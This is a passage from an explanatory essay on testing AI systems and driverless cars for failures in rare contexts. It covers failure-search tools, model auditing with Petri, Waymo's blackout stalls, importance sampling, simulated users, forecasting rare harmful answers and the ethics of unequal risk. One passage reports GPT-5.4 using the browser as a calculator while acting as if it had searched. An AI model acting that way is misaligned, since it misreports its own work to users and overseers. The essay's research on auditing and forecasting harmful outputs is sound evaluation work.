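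To decide which question to build on, the search uses a version of the upper confidence bound rule from bandit problems, except that it wants failures. Each candidate *v* gets the score

*p̂*(*v*) + *β*√(ln *N* / *n*(*v*)),

where *p̂* is the share of follow-up questions that the tested model got wrong, *n* is how many follow-ups the search has tried, *N* is the total for all the candidates and *β* sets the taste for exploration. Suppose one question has led to 40 failures in 100 tries and another to one failure in four. With *β* = 1, the scores are about 0.62 and 1.33, so the search goes to the less explored question. With *β* = 0.1 they are 0.42 and 0.36, and it keeps working on the familiar weakness.

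In a comparison on four models, ordinary benchmarks revealed 2 to 6 clusters of failures per model, and ProbeLLM revealed 10 to 19. Each test cost less than ten cents on average. The tested models got 31% to 90% of the generated questions wrong, but these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because ProbeLLM searches for failures.

The method has two limits for people in rare contexts. It works only for questions with checkable answers, which excludes most advice. It also treats failures that fit no cluster as noise, and these made up roughly a third to a half of the failures for the models reported. Some are probably flukes, but a failure in a rare context would also fit no cluster if that context had come up only once.

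*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether an AI agent's failure reflects its general behavior or is specific to one task. When an agent fails a task, a model proposes the cause and writes "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. The method attributes the error to the agent's general behavior if it recurs in at least two thirds of three or more siblings, and classifies it as specific to the task if it recurs in none.

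The researchers collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of models and supporting software, then condensed the failures into 536 descriptions. One described an agent that keeps planning a necessary action but never takes it. Human reviewers accepted 90% of the descriptions they checked.

The sibling test can still reject a real but intermittent fault. Suppose the fault occurs in 20% of attempts, and the agent tries each of three siblings three times. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in a given sibling is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The chance of seeing it in at least two siblings is about 48%, and the chance of seeing it in none is 13%. Changing the subject may also remove the unusual detail that caused the failure.

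The same idea works outside language. In *AutoODD* (2025), a language-model agent describes test cases that software can turn into images or simulator settings. A statistical model tracks where failures seem likely and where too little is known.

For behavior without a single right answer, developers can have one language model audit another. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains how Petri, an auditing tool, does this. The auditing model receives a short instruction about what to look for, invents a scenario, and talks to the tested model, which produces a transcript. In that study's version, the conversation lasts up to 30 turns. Normally, the auditing model can also go back and try a different approach.

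Petri 2.0 came with 181 of these instructions. An audit can depart somewhat from its instruction, but if none of the 181 resembles a rare context, the auditor may never test anything like it.

An audit's result can also depend on what the auditor knows. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving a Petri auditor access to a codebase sometimes reduced how much bad behavior it drew out, and that giving it transcripts of the tested model's earlier behavior had no convincing benefit. An audit that finds no bad behavior is therefore fairly weak evidence of safety if the developer has tried only one setup.

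A person who knows the context can direct the search for failures. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a system in which a human auditor chooses a persona, a product and the kinds of failure to look for, and an AI agent suggests messages to send to a shopping assistant. The auditor can use, change or ignore these suggestions. A deaf customer could probably think of better personas of deaf shoppers than most engineers could.

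### Asking people outside the company

San Francisco officials identified one dangerous context for driverless cars more than two years before it caused serious trouble. In October 2023, the board of the city's transportation authority heard a presentation titled *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (SFCTA, 2023). Its concerns about driverless fleets in major events and disasters included power cuts to traffic signals and the loss of mobile coverage between the cars and the people supporting them.

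On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and the blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

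The context was on Waymo's own list, but testing one car at one dark signal would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when many cars need help at once. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after an hour 1,200 requests are waiting and the delay is 12 minutes.

The officials didn't predict this exact mechanism, and a long enough list of worries will include some that come true. But they had already seen groups of driverless cars stall in 2023, and they were considering the whole street network, while a developer's tests often cover one vehicle at a time. They also mentioned major events in their heading. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the mayor asked California for statewide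 rules on major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymos on the Fourth of July.

The city also had records that state regulators lacked. The state tracked collisions but not blocked streets or interference with fire trucks, according to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*. By early August 2023, the fire department had about 50 written reports of such interference from that year (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). Firefighters filed these as "Unusual Occurrence" reports until June, when the department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" (Mission Local, 2023). The city's emergency department later began sending the robotaxi companies the location of each active fire and how far away to stay.

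Other outsiders have similar knowledge. A researcher learned about the backward-moving wheelchair user because they were friends, and a disability group could supply many more such cases. A rural doctor would know if the local laboratory is slow to return the blood counts that matter for Epic's sepsis model. But these people can seldom say how often a system fails, and a developer that consults only organized groups will miss people whom no group represents.

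### Deciding what to test first

All this searching can produce far more contexts than a developer can test properly. Some tools help by attaching a severity score to each weakness, as *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) does for a small image-and-text model. A ranking by harm also needs to account for how many people encounter the weakness and whether they can get out of the way. For a car, a simple estimate is

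serious injuries per year = encounters × chance of failure × chance that a failure injures someone who doesn't avoid it × share of people who can't avoid it.

The figures in this table are invented:

| | Pedestrians in heavy rain | Road workers behind cones | People moving a wheelchair backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 400,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Encounters per year | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
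| Chance of failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of serious injury if not avoided | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Share who can't avoid the car | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Serious injuries per year | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Yearly risk per person | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |

The two rankings are opposite. A developer who wants to prevent the most injuries would start with rain, while one who wants to reduce the highest individual risk would start with the wheelchair users. If the developer ignored people's ability to avoid the car, the rain problem would look 20 times as harmful as the wheelchair problem instead of five times.

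A ranking by total harm depends on how the developer divides up contexts, as in the earlier example of a thousand rare faults. A ranking by individual risk does too, because splitting the road workers by shift might reveal a few people at much higher risk than 1 in 500. The chance of failure is also very uncertain when a context has only a handful of test cases.

Even a developer who cares only about preventing as many injuries as possible should rank problems by injuries prevented per dollar, not by total harm alone, because some problems are much cheaper to fix. Suppose that fixing 90% of the rain failures takes $20 million of new sensors and testing, and fixing 90% of the wheelchair failures takes $100,000 of closed-course tests and retraining. The rain work prevents 0.09 injuries a year per million dollars and the wheelchair work prevents 3.6, so that developer should start with the wheelchair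 users too.

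## How can a failure rate be measured when examples are few?

Closed-course tests are cheap partly because testing inside a rare context takes few cases. In the earlier example, the context makes up 1 in 100,000 uses, and the system fails in it 20% of the time. About 15 cases from that context will very probably include a failure, while random sampling from all uses would need about 1.5 million cases to be as likely to find one.

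That only establishes that there is a problem. If 3 of the 15 cases fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from 4% to 48%. To estimate a failure rate *r* to within a margin *d*, at 95% confidence, the developer needs about

1.96² · *r*(1 − *r*)/*d*²

cases. For a 20% rate and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 246. Random testing would take nearly 25 million cases to include that many.

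These figures assume that the cases are independent and typical of the context. Fifty crossings by one wheelchair user on one afternoon provide less evidence than fifty by different people on different streets. Targeting is not enough if failures are rare even within the context. If a car misjudges a wheelchair user in 1 of every 10,000 crossings, the developer needs about 30,000 crossings to have a good chance of seeing it happen at least once.

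### Testing rare cases more often, then reweighting

A developer that concentrates its tests on rare contexts will see far more failures than its users do. To recover the overall failure rate, it can count each failure according to how common that kind of case really is. This is called importance sampling. Suppose context *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of real use and a share *q*ₖ of the tests, and has a failure rate of *r*ₖ. If each failure counts as *p*ₖ/*q*ₖ of a failure, the average over all tests is

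Σ *q*ₖ · *r*ₖ · (*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ) = Σ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ,

which is the failure rate in real use. For example, a developer might split 20,000 tests equally between ordinary cases and a rare context:

| | Ordinary cases | Rare context |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 99% | 1% |
| Failure rate | 0.01% | 20% |
| Tests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 2,000 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 |
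| Weighted failures | 1.98 | 40 |

The 20,000 tests produced 2,001 failures, which would be a failure rate of 10% without the weights. The weighted count is 41.98, which gives the correct estimate of 0.21%. Random testing would need about 180,000 cases to be as precise.

The gain in precision depends on ordinary cases rarely failing. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single ordinary failure, which counts as almost two failures. If ordinary cases failed 0.2% of the time instead of 0.01%, this split would be no more precise than random testing.

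The method gives the wrong overall failure rate if the developer misjudges how often the rare context occurs. If the context makes up 3% of use, the true rate is 0.61%, but weights based on 1% give 0.21%, and more tests only make that wrong estimate look more certain. Nobody counts the pedestrians who move a wheelchair backward, so a developer could easily be off by more than a factor of three. The 20% failure rate within the context doesn't depend on this frequency, though, and it matters most to someone in that context.

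Importance sampling also needs some chance of testing every kind of case that can fail. A kind that is never tested adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight.

Reweighting can also mislead a developer that misunderstands why its data has changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They reweighted old data to resemble new data and used it to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. When users really had become less active, the estimate was off by only 0.01. When a simulated software fault recorded half of the users as inactive, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming nothing had changed. The reweighting had treated users with missing records as if they had stopped listening.

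### Making crashes more likely in simulation

An average American driver crashes about once every 500,000 miles, so it takes hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving to confirm that a driverless car is as safe as a person. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used importance sampling to greatly reduce the number of miles needed.

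Researchers built simulated traffic from records of human driving and trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. The rest of the traffic drives normally. If a human driver would cut in at a given moment once in 1,000 times and the network makes it happen once in ten, a crash that follows counts as a hundredth of a crash. Most moments in traffic contain no useful information about crashes, so the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the data.

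On a simulated 400-metre stretch of highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 6 million runs with normal traffic and 1 in 310 with the trained traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs with the trained traffic, 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed with normal traffic. The researchers also tested a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two test tracks. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, around 100,000 times fewer than with normal traffic.

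When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean relative to the simulated traffic, so how well the estimates apply to real roads depends on how realistic that traffic is. The simulation varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so it could not have revealed Waymo's trouble with school buses, floods or police hand signals.

Newer simulators also generate what the car's cameras and other sensors would detect. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) explains that many of them reconstruct scenes from recorded drives, so they work poorly on anything very different from the recordings. OmniDreams instead generates new scenes that respond to the car's actions. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, does too. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge variety of videos, so it can depict things Waymo's cars have never encountered.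 Engineers can request a scene in words, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street.

Waymo's San Antonio flood incident happened about two months later. The company may not have tested its software on many simulated floods by then, or the simulated floods may have been too easy. Being able to simulate a rare event does not guarantee that the car will handle a real one.

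### Checking a simulator against events nobody has recorded

Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely its simulated results match real ones. For common kinds of crash, a developer can at least compare a simulator with accident statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes how to adjust how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the mix of crash types matches the real one. The method relies on the simplifying assumption that doubling a mistake's frequency doubles the number of crashes it causes.

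*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated and real crashes using measures such as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares of each crash type. A small distance is weak evidence about rare events. If a type of crash makes up 1 in 10,000 real crashes and an otherwise perfect simulator never produces it, the distance is only 0.0001.

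If an event has never been recorded, the developer can stage a few real examples and see whether the simulator predicted the results. Suppose the simulator gives a 1% failure rate for people who move their wheelchairs backward, and the car fails in 3 of 20 staged crossings. The simulator is almost certainly wrong, because a 1% failure rate would produce three or more failures only about one time in a thousand. If the car instead succeeded in all 20 crossings, that would be much weaker evidence that the simulator is right, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

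The developer can learn more from the same 20 crossings by measuring what happens in every crossing, such as how far away the car first detects the person, and comparing the results with the simulation. The staged crossings still have to include whatever makes the real ones difficult, which Waymo's parking-lot session in Austin may not have done.

### How realistic are simulated users?

Developers of AI agents often have a language model play the customer, because it is faster and cheaper than recruiting people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models as customers of an AI agent, using the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A developer using the model that produced the highest success rate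 would have estimated the failure rate at 22% instead of 36%.

Real customers were harder to serve than simulated ones. They gave less information at once and were more likely to complain when something went wrong. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. In a small trial, one model's overall realism score fell after it was given instructions based on these findings.

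Simulated users are also less accurate for some groups than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do online shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The simulated success rate differed from the real one by an average of 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American English speakers. Among adults under 35, it was off by 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers and 18.9 for Indian participants.

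Some error would appear even with perfect simulated users. The researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each, and tasks with unusually good or bad results in five runs tend to have more average results afterwards. But this should affect all the groups similarly, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between dialects. Simulated users may therefore be least reliable for the people who are hardest for a developer to recruit. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

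Another approach is to reuse what real people wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, replaces the last answer with one from an unreleased model, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. For three releases in the GPT-5 series, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release.

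OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The largest forecast errors occurred mainly because the test setup didn't quite match the real product. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

Since the conversations are a random sample of real ones, each context appears at roughly its true frequency and the developer doesn't need to weight them. But rare failures are still hard to find, as in any random sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for it, as importance sampling does.

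### Borrowing data from similar groups

Sometimes a developer can't find enough people. Seshadri and colleagues could recruit only 22 speakers of African American English aged 55 or over. Each did four tasks, and the agent succeeded 33.4% of the time. If the 88 results are independent, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

Partial pooling compensates for small numbers by moving a group's estimate part of the way toward the average for similar groups:

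estimate = *w* · (the group's own rate) + (1 − *w*) · (shared average), with *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

Here *s* is the standard error of the group's own rate, and *τ* is how much the true rates of such groups typically differ. The estimate stays close to the group's own rate when the group has plenty of data, because *s* is then small, and moves most of the way to the average when the group has little.

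Suppose *τ* is also 5 points, so *w* is about a half. A natural group to pool with the older one is African American English speakers aged 35 to 54, which had about 40 people and a success rate of 39.9%. The shared average, which gives more weight to the larger group, is 37.0%, and pooling raises the older group's estimate from 33.4% to 35.2%. If this value of *τ* is right and there are enough similar groups to estimate the shared average precisely, pooling reduces the typical error from 5 points to about 3.5. Achieving the same reduction without pooling would take twice as many participants.

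A developer might instead decide that age matters more than dialect and pool the 22 African American English speakers with Standard American English speakers aged 55 or over, whose success rate was 52.1%. The shared average is then 43.8%, which raises the estimate for the African American English speakers to 38.6%, lowers the other group's to 48.9%, and shrinks the gap between them from nearly 19 points to about 10. The larger gap is probably real, because it remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

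Pooling hides more of the gap when the group is smaller. With five participants instead of 22 and the same success rate, the gap would shrink to about 5 points. A higher *τ* would preserve more of it, but two groups are too few to estimate *τ* from the data, so the developer has to guess. The developer should therefore report the unpooled rate as well. Otherwise, pooling people who move their wheelchairs backward with all other wheelchair users could make a serious fault look mild.

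### Forecasting failures that the test didn't contain

A language model can pass every test even if it was more likely to fail some than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast how a model will behave with many more users. For each test question, they estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer will be harmful. They then use extreme-value statistics, which deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest *p* among a much larger set of questions.

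The researchers convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and calculate the share of questions that exceeds each score. For the highest scores, the logarithm of that share often falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises, so they fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose that 1 question in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when questions become ten times as rare. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to about 2.7 for 1 question in 10,000 and 1.8 for 1 in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions should therefore have about a 1.7% chance of getting a harmful answer, even if the riskiest in a test of 1,000 had only a 1 in 10,000 chance.

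In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 requests per substance, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Their average error on this task was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

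Estimating the probability of a rare harmful answer can take a very large number of answers to each question. The 2026 paper *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces that number with importance sampling. It creates an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and reweights that version's answers to match the original model. With 500 answers, this method could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

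All these forecasts assume that the test includes the kinds of question that will cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the real questions differ from the test questions. A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), shows that the forecast can fail even when both sets of questions come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum used real messages to ChatGPT marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

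This can happen when a small test misses a rare kind of input. In another of their experiments, a dangerous kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting method can't solve this if results on common inputs carry little information about rare ones. They instead trained the model so that its worst failures followed the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in an artificial password game and, in a gentler version, by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. But the training data has to include the rare inputs, so the method doesn't help with a context nobody has found. For a known context, a developer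 can collect a few hundred questions from it and forecast its worst results separately.

### Dividing a test budget

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 tests of a driving system across three contexts. Ordinary conditions make up 95% of encounters and have a 0.1% failure rate, heavy rain makes up 4.9% and has a 1% failure rate, and unusual wheelchair movements make up 0.1% and have a 20% failure rate. The developer would have to guess these failure rates from a small pilot. The last two columns show the margins of error in percentage points, at 95% confidence.

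| Plan | Ordinary | Rain | Wheelchair | Overall failure rate (0.164%) | Wheelchair failure rate (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 9,500 | 490 | 10 | ±0.078 | ±25 |
| Most precise overall rate | 8,506 | 1,381 | 113 | ±0.069 | ±7 |
| Equal shares | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | ±0.103 | ±1.4 |
| Reserve 246 for wheelchairs | 8,392 | 1,362 | 246 | ±0.069 | ±5 |

The second plan divides the tests in proportion to *p*√(*r*(1 − *r*)), where *p* is a context's share of use and *r* is its failure rate. The last plan reserves 246 tests for the wheelchair context and divides the rest by the same formula. It is the best compromise here, because moving 133 tests to the wheelchair context barely changes the overall estimate.

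If tests differ in cost, the most precise plan divides each context's share by the square root of its cost per test. A context whose tests cost 100 times as much would get about a tenth as many tests as it would otherwise. Extreme-value forecasts can also guide spending. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing test questions. They chose the better option 63% of the time, and 79% when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

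Reserving 246 tests for one rare context is easy, but a hundred such contexts would take 24,600. The developer could instead start with 15 tests in each, or 1,500 in total. If ten of the contexts have a 20% failure rate and the other ninety have a 1% rate, about 22 will produce at least one failure, including nearly all of the ten bad ones. Bringing those 22 to 246 tests each takes about 5,100 more, which leaves about 3,400 for ordinary conditions and rain. A context with no failures in its first 15 tests could have a failure rate as high as 18%, so the developer should return to it when it has more money.

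## Is it fair to let some people bear more of the risk than others?

Even with a good test budget, a developer will sometimes know that its system is dangerous in a rare context and must decide whether to release it anyway. Suppose a release would lower the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 10 million people and raise it by 20 in 100,000 for 10,000 people in a rare context. On average, it would prevent 100 deaths a year and add 2. These are net figures, so those 10,000 people would be less safe even after counting any protection the system gives them elsewhere.

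### Adding up the benefits

Under standard utilitarianism, the right action is the one with the best total of everyone's gains and losses. The release saves a net 98 lives, so on this view the developer should go ahead. American regulators reason in much the same way. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) describes executive orders, beginning with one from President Reagan, that direct federal agencies to choose the rules with the largest expected net benefit to society.

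Under this view, the developer must still take the fault into account. If the developer could fix it by delaying the release, each week of delay would lead to about 1.9 deaths, while each week of the fault after release would lead to about 0.04. Delay is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise last more than about 50 times as long as the delay. A fault that takes 150 weeks to fix through user reports, as in the earlier example, would justify a delay of up to about three weeks.

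Critics such as John Rawls object that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. As Steuwer (2021) puts it in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, utilitarianism treats gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. His example comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A worker called Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. With enough viewers, their combined annoyance outweighs his pain, yet leaving him there seems plainly wrong.

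The objection is weaker against the release because the 100 people the release would save are also separate persons, each with a life to lose. The objection would be much stronger if the 10 million people were only getting cheaper taxi rides.

### Priority to the worst off

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a single product is questionable. If we apply it anyway and take "least advantaged" to mean "at the highest risk of death", whether unequal risk is fair depends on how much risk people faced before the release.

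| Yearly deaths per 100,000 | The 10 million | The 10,000 | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts at the same risk | 10 → 9 | 10 → 30 | Rises from 10 to 30 |
| The majority starts at a higher risk | 50 → 49 | 10 → 30 | Falls from 50 to 49 |

The principle rules out the release in the first row and allows it in the second. But Rawls was concerned with people's prospects over their whole lives, including income and opportunity. If the 10,000 are mostly disabled people on low incomes, they may be the least advantaged group in both rows.

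A milder view gives the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, mentions a version that applies this weight to each person's expected well-being. This view would block the release only if a death in the rare context counted for more than 50 times as much as a death outside it, which is a very large weight.

### Justifying the release to each person

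Under Scanlon's theory, contractualism, we must be able to justify an action to every person it affects. Many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint, so we compare the strongest individual complaint on each side. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure complaints by people's prospects beforehand (the ex ante view) or by how things turn out (the ex post view).

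*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child. We can therefore justify it to all of them, even though about a thousand will die. But Frick would reject a third vaccine that is certain to fail a thousand children whom we can name in advance.

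On the ex ante view, each person in the rare context can object to an extra risk of 20 in 100,000. Each of the 10 million can object to missing a risk reduction of only 1 in 100,000. The people in the rare context have the stronger complaint, so the developer shouldn't release the system as it stands.

The ex post view usually forbids more than the ex ante view, but here it is more permissive. There is an 86% chance that at least one person in the rare context will die in the first year because of the release. Anyone who dies because of the release has the strongest possible complaint, but so does anyone who would die without it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a similar case, in which ambulances that ignore traffic rules kill one person and save two. He argues that when the harms on both sides are comparable, the number of people harmed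 can decide the matter. Not all contractualists accept this, but those who do can allow the release.

If the release offered only cheaper rides, there would be no tie, because nobody's loss from paying more for a taxi is comparable to a death. Endörfer's version would therefore forbid the release.

### When nobody knows who is at risk

Frick's view has the awkward implication that a developer could keep a release acceptable by not searching thoroughly for rare contexts. Before the developer discovers the context, it can't tell who the 10,000 are. As far as it knows, the release lowers the risk of each of the 10.01 million people by about 0.98 in 100,000, which is in everyone's interest. Once it finds out who the 10,000 are, the same release becomes wrong on Frick's view.

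Rüger objects to this kind of dependence on knowledge. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. The villain will either shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, which will crack and leave those hostages with slightly worse lives (9.5 out of 10). If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, we should save her under contractualism.

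Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view, we should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why the opaque glass should matter.

Frick's defense is that there are justifiable limits on what we should spend to find out who will be harmed. This presumably means that a developer has to find out when doing so is cheap, and cannot stay ignorant just because it is convenient.

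Steuwer offers a better solution for rare contexts. He imagines a dust cloud that will kill the one Californian, out of 40 million, who has a particular genetic trait. Nobody knows who has it, but that person already exists and is certain to die if the cloud comes. Steuwer therefore argues that this person has a complaint against certain death, not against a 1-in-40-million risk. Similarly, the woman who pushes her wheelchair backward is in her rare context whether or not a developer has heard of her, so on this view her complaint is against the risk she actually faces.

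Neither version of the ex ante view handles large numbers of people well on its own. Francis imagines choosing between saving one named man from certain death and saving 800 people whom a lottery will pick from 8 million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, so the standard ex ante view favors the man. Frick avoids this result by adding a separate moral reason to promote well-being. Francis argues instead that even a small risk of death is serious enough to weigh against a certain death, so the small risks can add up. If the same applies to the release, the combined claims of the 10 million are 50 times as strong as those of the 10,000.

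John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that the ex ante view identifies something important but may not be a complete ethics of risk. That seems right. The 10,000 people have a real complaint about the release, but it isn't obvious that their complaint should decide the matter when 98 lives depend on it.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. Morgan-Knapp quotes a later version that sets out when exposure is acceptable. The exposure must be part of a social practice that continually aims at justice and works to the exposed person's advantage, and she must accept the practice by using its benefits. She must also have as much influence over her risk as everyone in her position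 could have without losing those benefits. Ordinary driving is an example of fair risk exposure for most people, since each driver endangers others and gets the same freedom to travel in return.

The 10,000 get no such exchange from the release if only safety counts, but they might if driverless taxis also gave them a reliable way to get to work. A lot depends on how broadly we define the practice, and Hansson defines it as a whole sector, such as transport or health care. Morgan-Knapp replies that this doesn't help the Amish, who face danger from other people's cars but don't want to use cars themselves. The transport sector as a whole leaves them worse off, so Hansson's rule seems to forbid modern transport.

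Morgan-Knapp would instead change the terms until nobody can expect to lose. The developer can give the people at risk a share of the benefits, or add more safety measures for them than a cost-benefit analysis would require. Suppose people consider $100 a year fair payment for a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Each person in the rare context would need $2,000 a year, or $20 million in total. The 10 million people who gain would each pay $2 for a reduction in risk worth $100. The Nash bargaining solution described earlier also requires that no group do worse than it would without an agreement.

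If companies pay people to accept risk, they may put more of it on poor people, whose acceptance is cheaper to buy because an extra dollar usually matters more to them. Morgan-Knapp acknowledges this problem, which is worse if past injustice made those people poor.

Endörfer describes a farmer who loses an arm to falling aircraft debris, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance. Paying everyone under the flight path $0.50 has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to each person who is injured, but it would be callous to tell the farmer that his 50 cents had already compensated him. The people who are hurt need most of the money. No payment can make up for a death, which is a good reason to spend on safety first.

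### Is a release an experiment on people?

van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if there is so little experience of using it that nobody can readily judge its risks and benefits from that experience. Releasing it is then a social experiment, whatever the developer calls it. By this standard, a system with millions of miles behind it may no longer be experimental in ordinary traffic but may still be experimental around school buses.

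The *Belmont Report*, a US commission's 1979 guide to research ethics, distinguishes practice, which aims only to help a particular patient, from research, which aims to produce general knowledge. Learning from deployment can have both aims. The report recommends ethical review for any activity with an element of research, which would include many software updates if we took it literally.

Its principles are still useful here. One is that researchers should not choose subjects from groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results. People in a rare context will benefit if the failures they experience lead to a fix, but part of that benefit is only the removal of a danger the release created. If the developer decides the group is too small to be worth a fix, its members do not benefit.

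Van de Poel adapts principles like these into 16 conditions for new technology. They are considerations to weigh, not a checklist, and several bear directly on rare contexts:

- The developer has no other reasonable way to learn about the risks.
- It monitors the results, and can and will change or stop the experiment.
- It contains the risks as far as reasonably possible and expands deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more.
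- Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or gain particularly from the technology.
- The developer can reverse any harm or, where that is impossible, compensates people for it.

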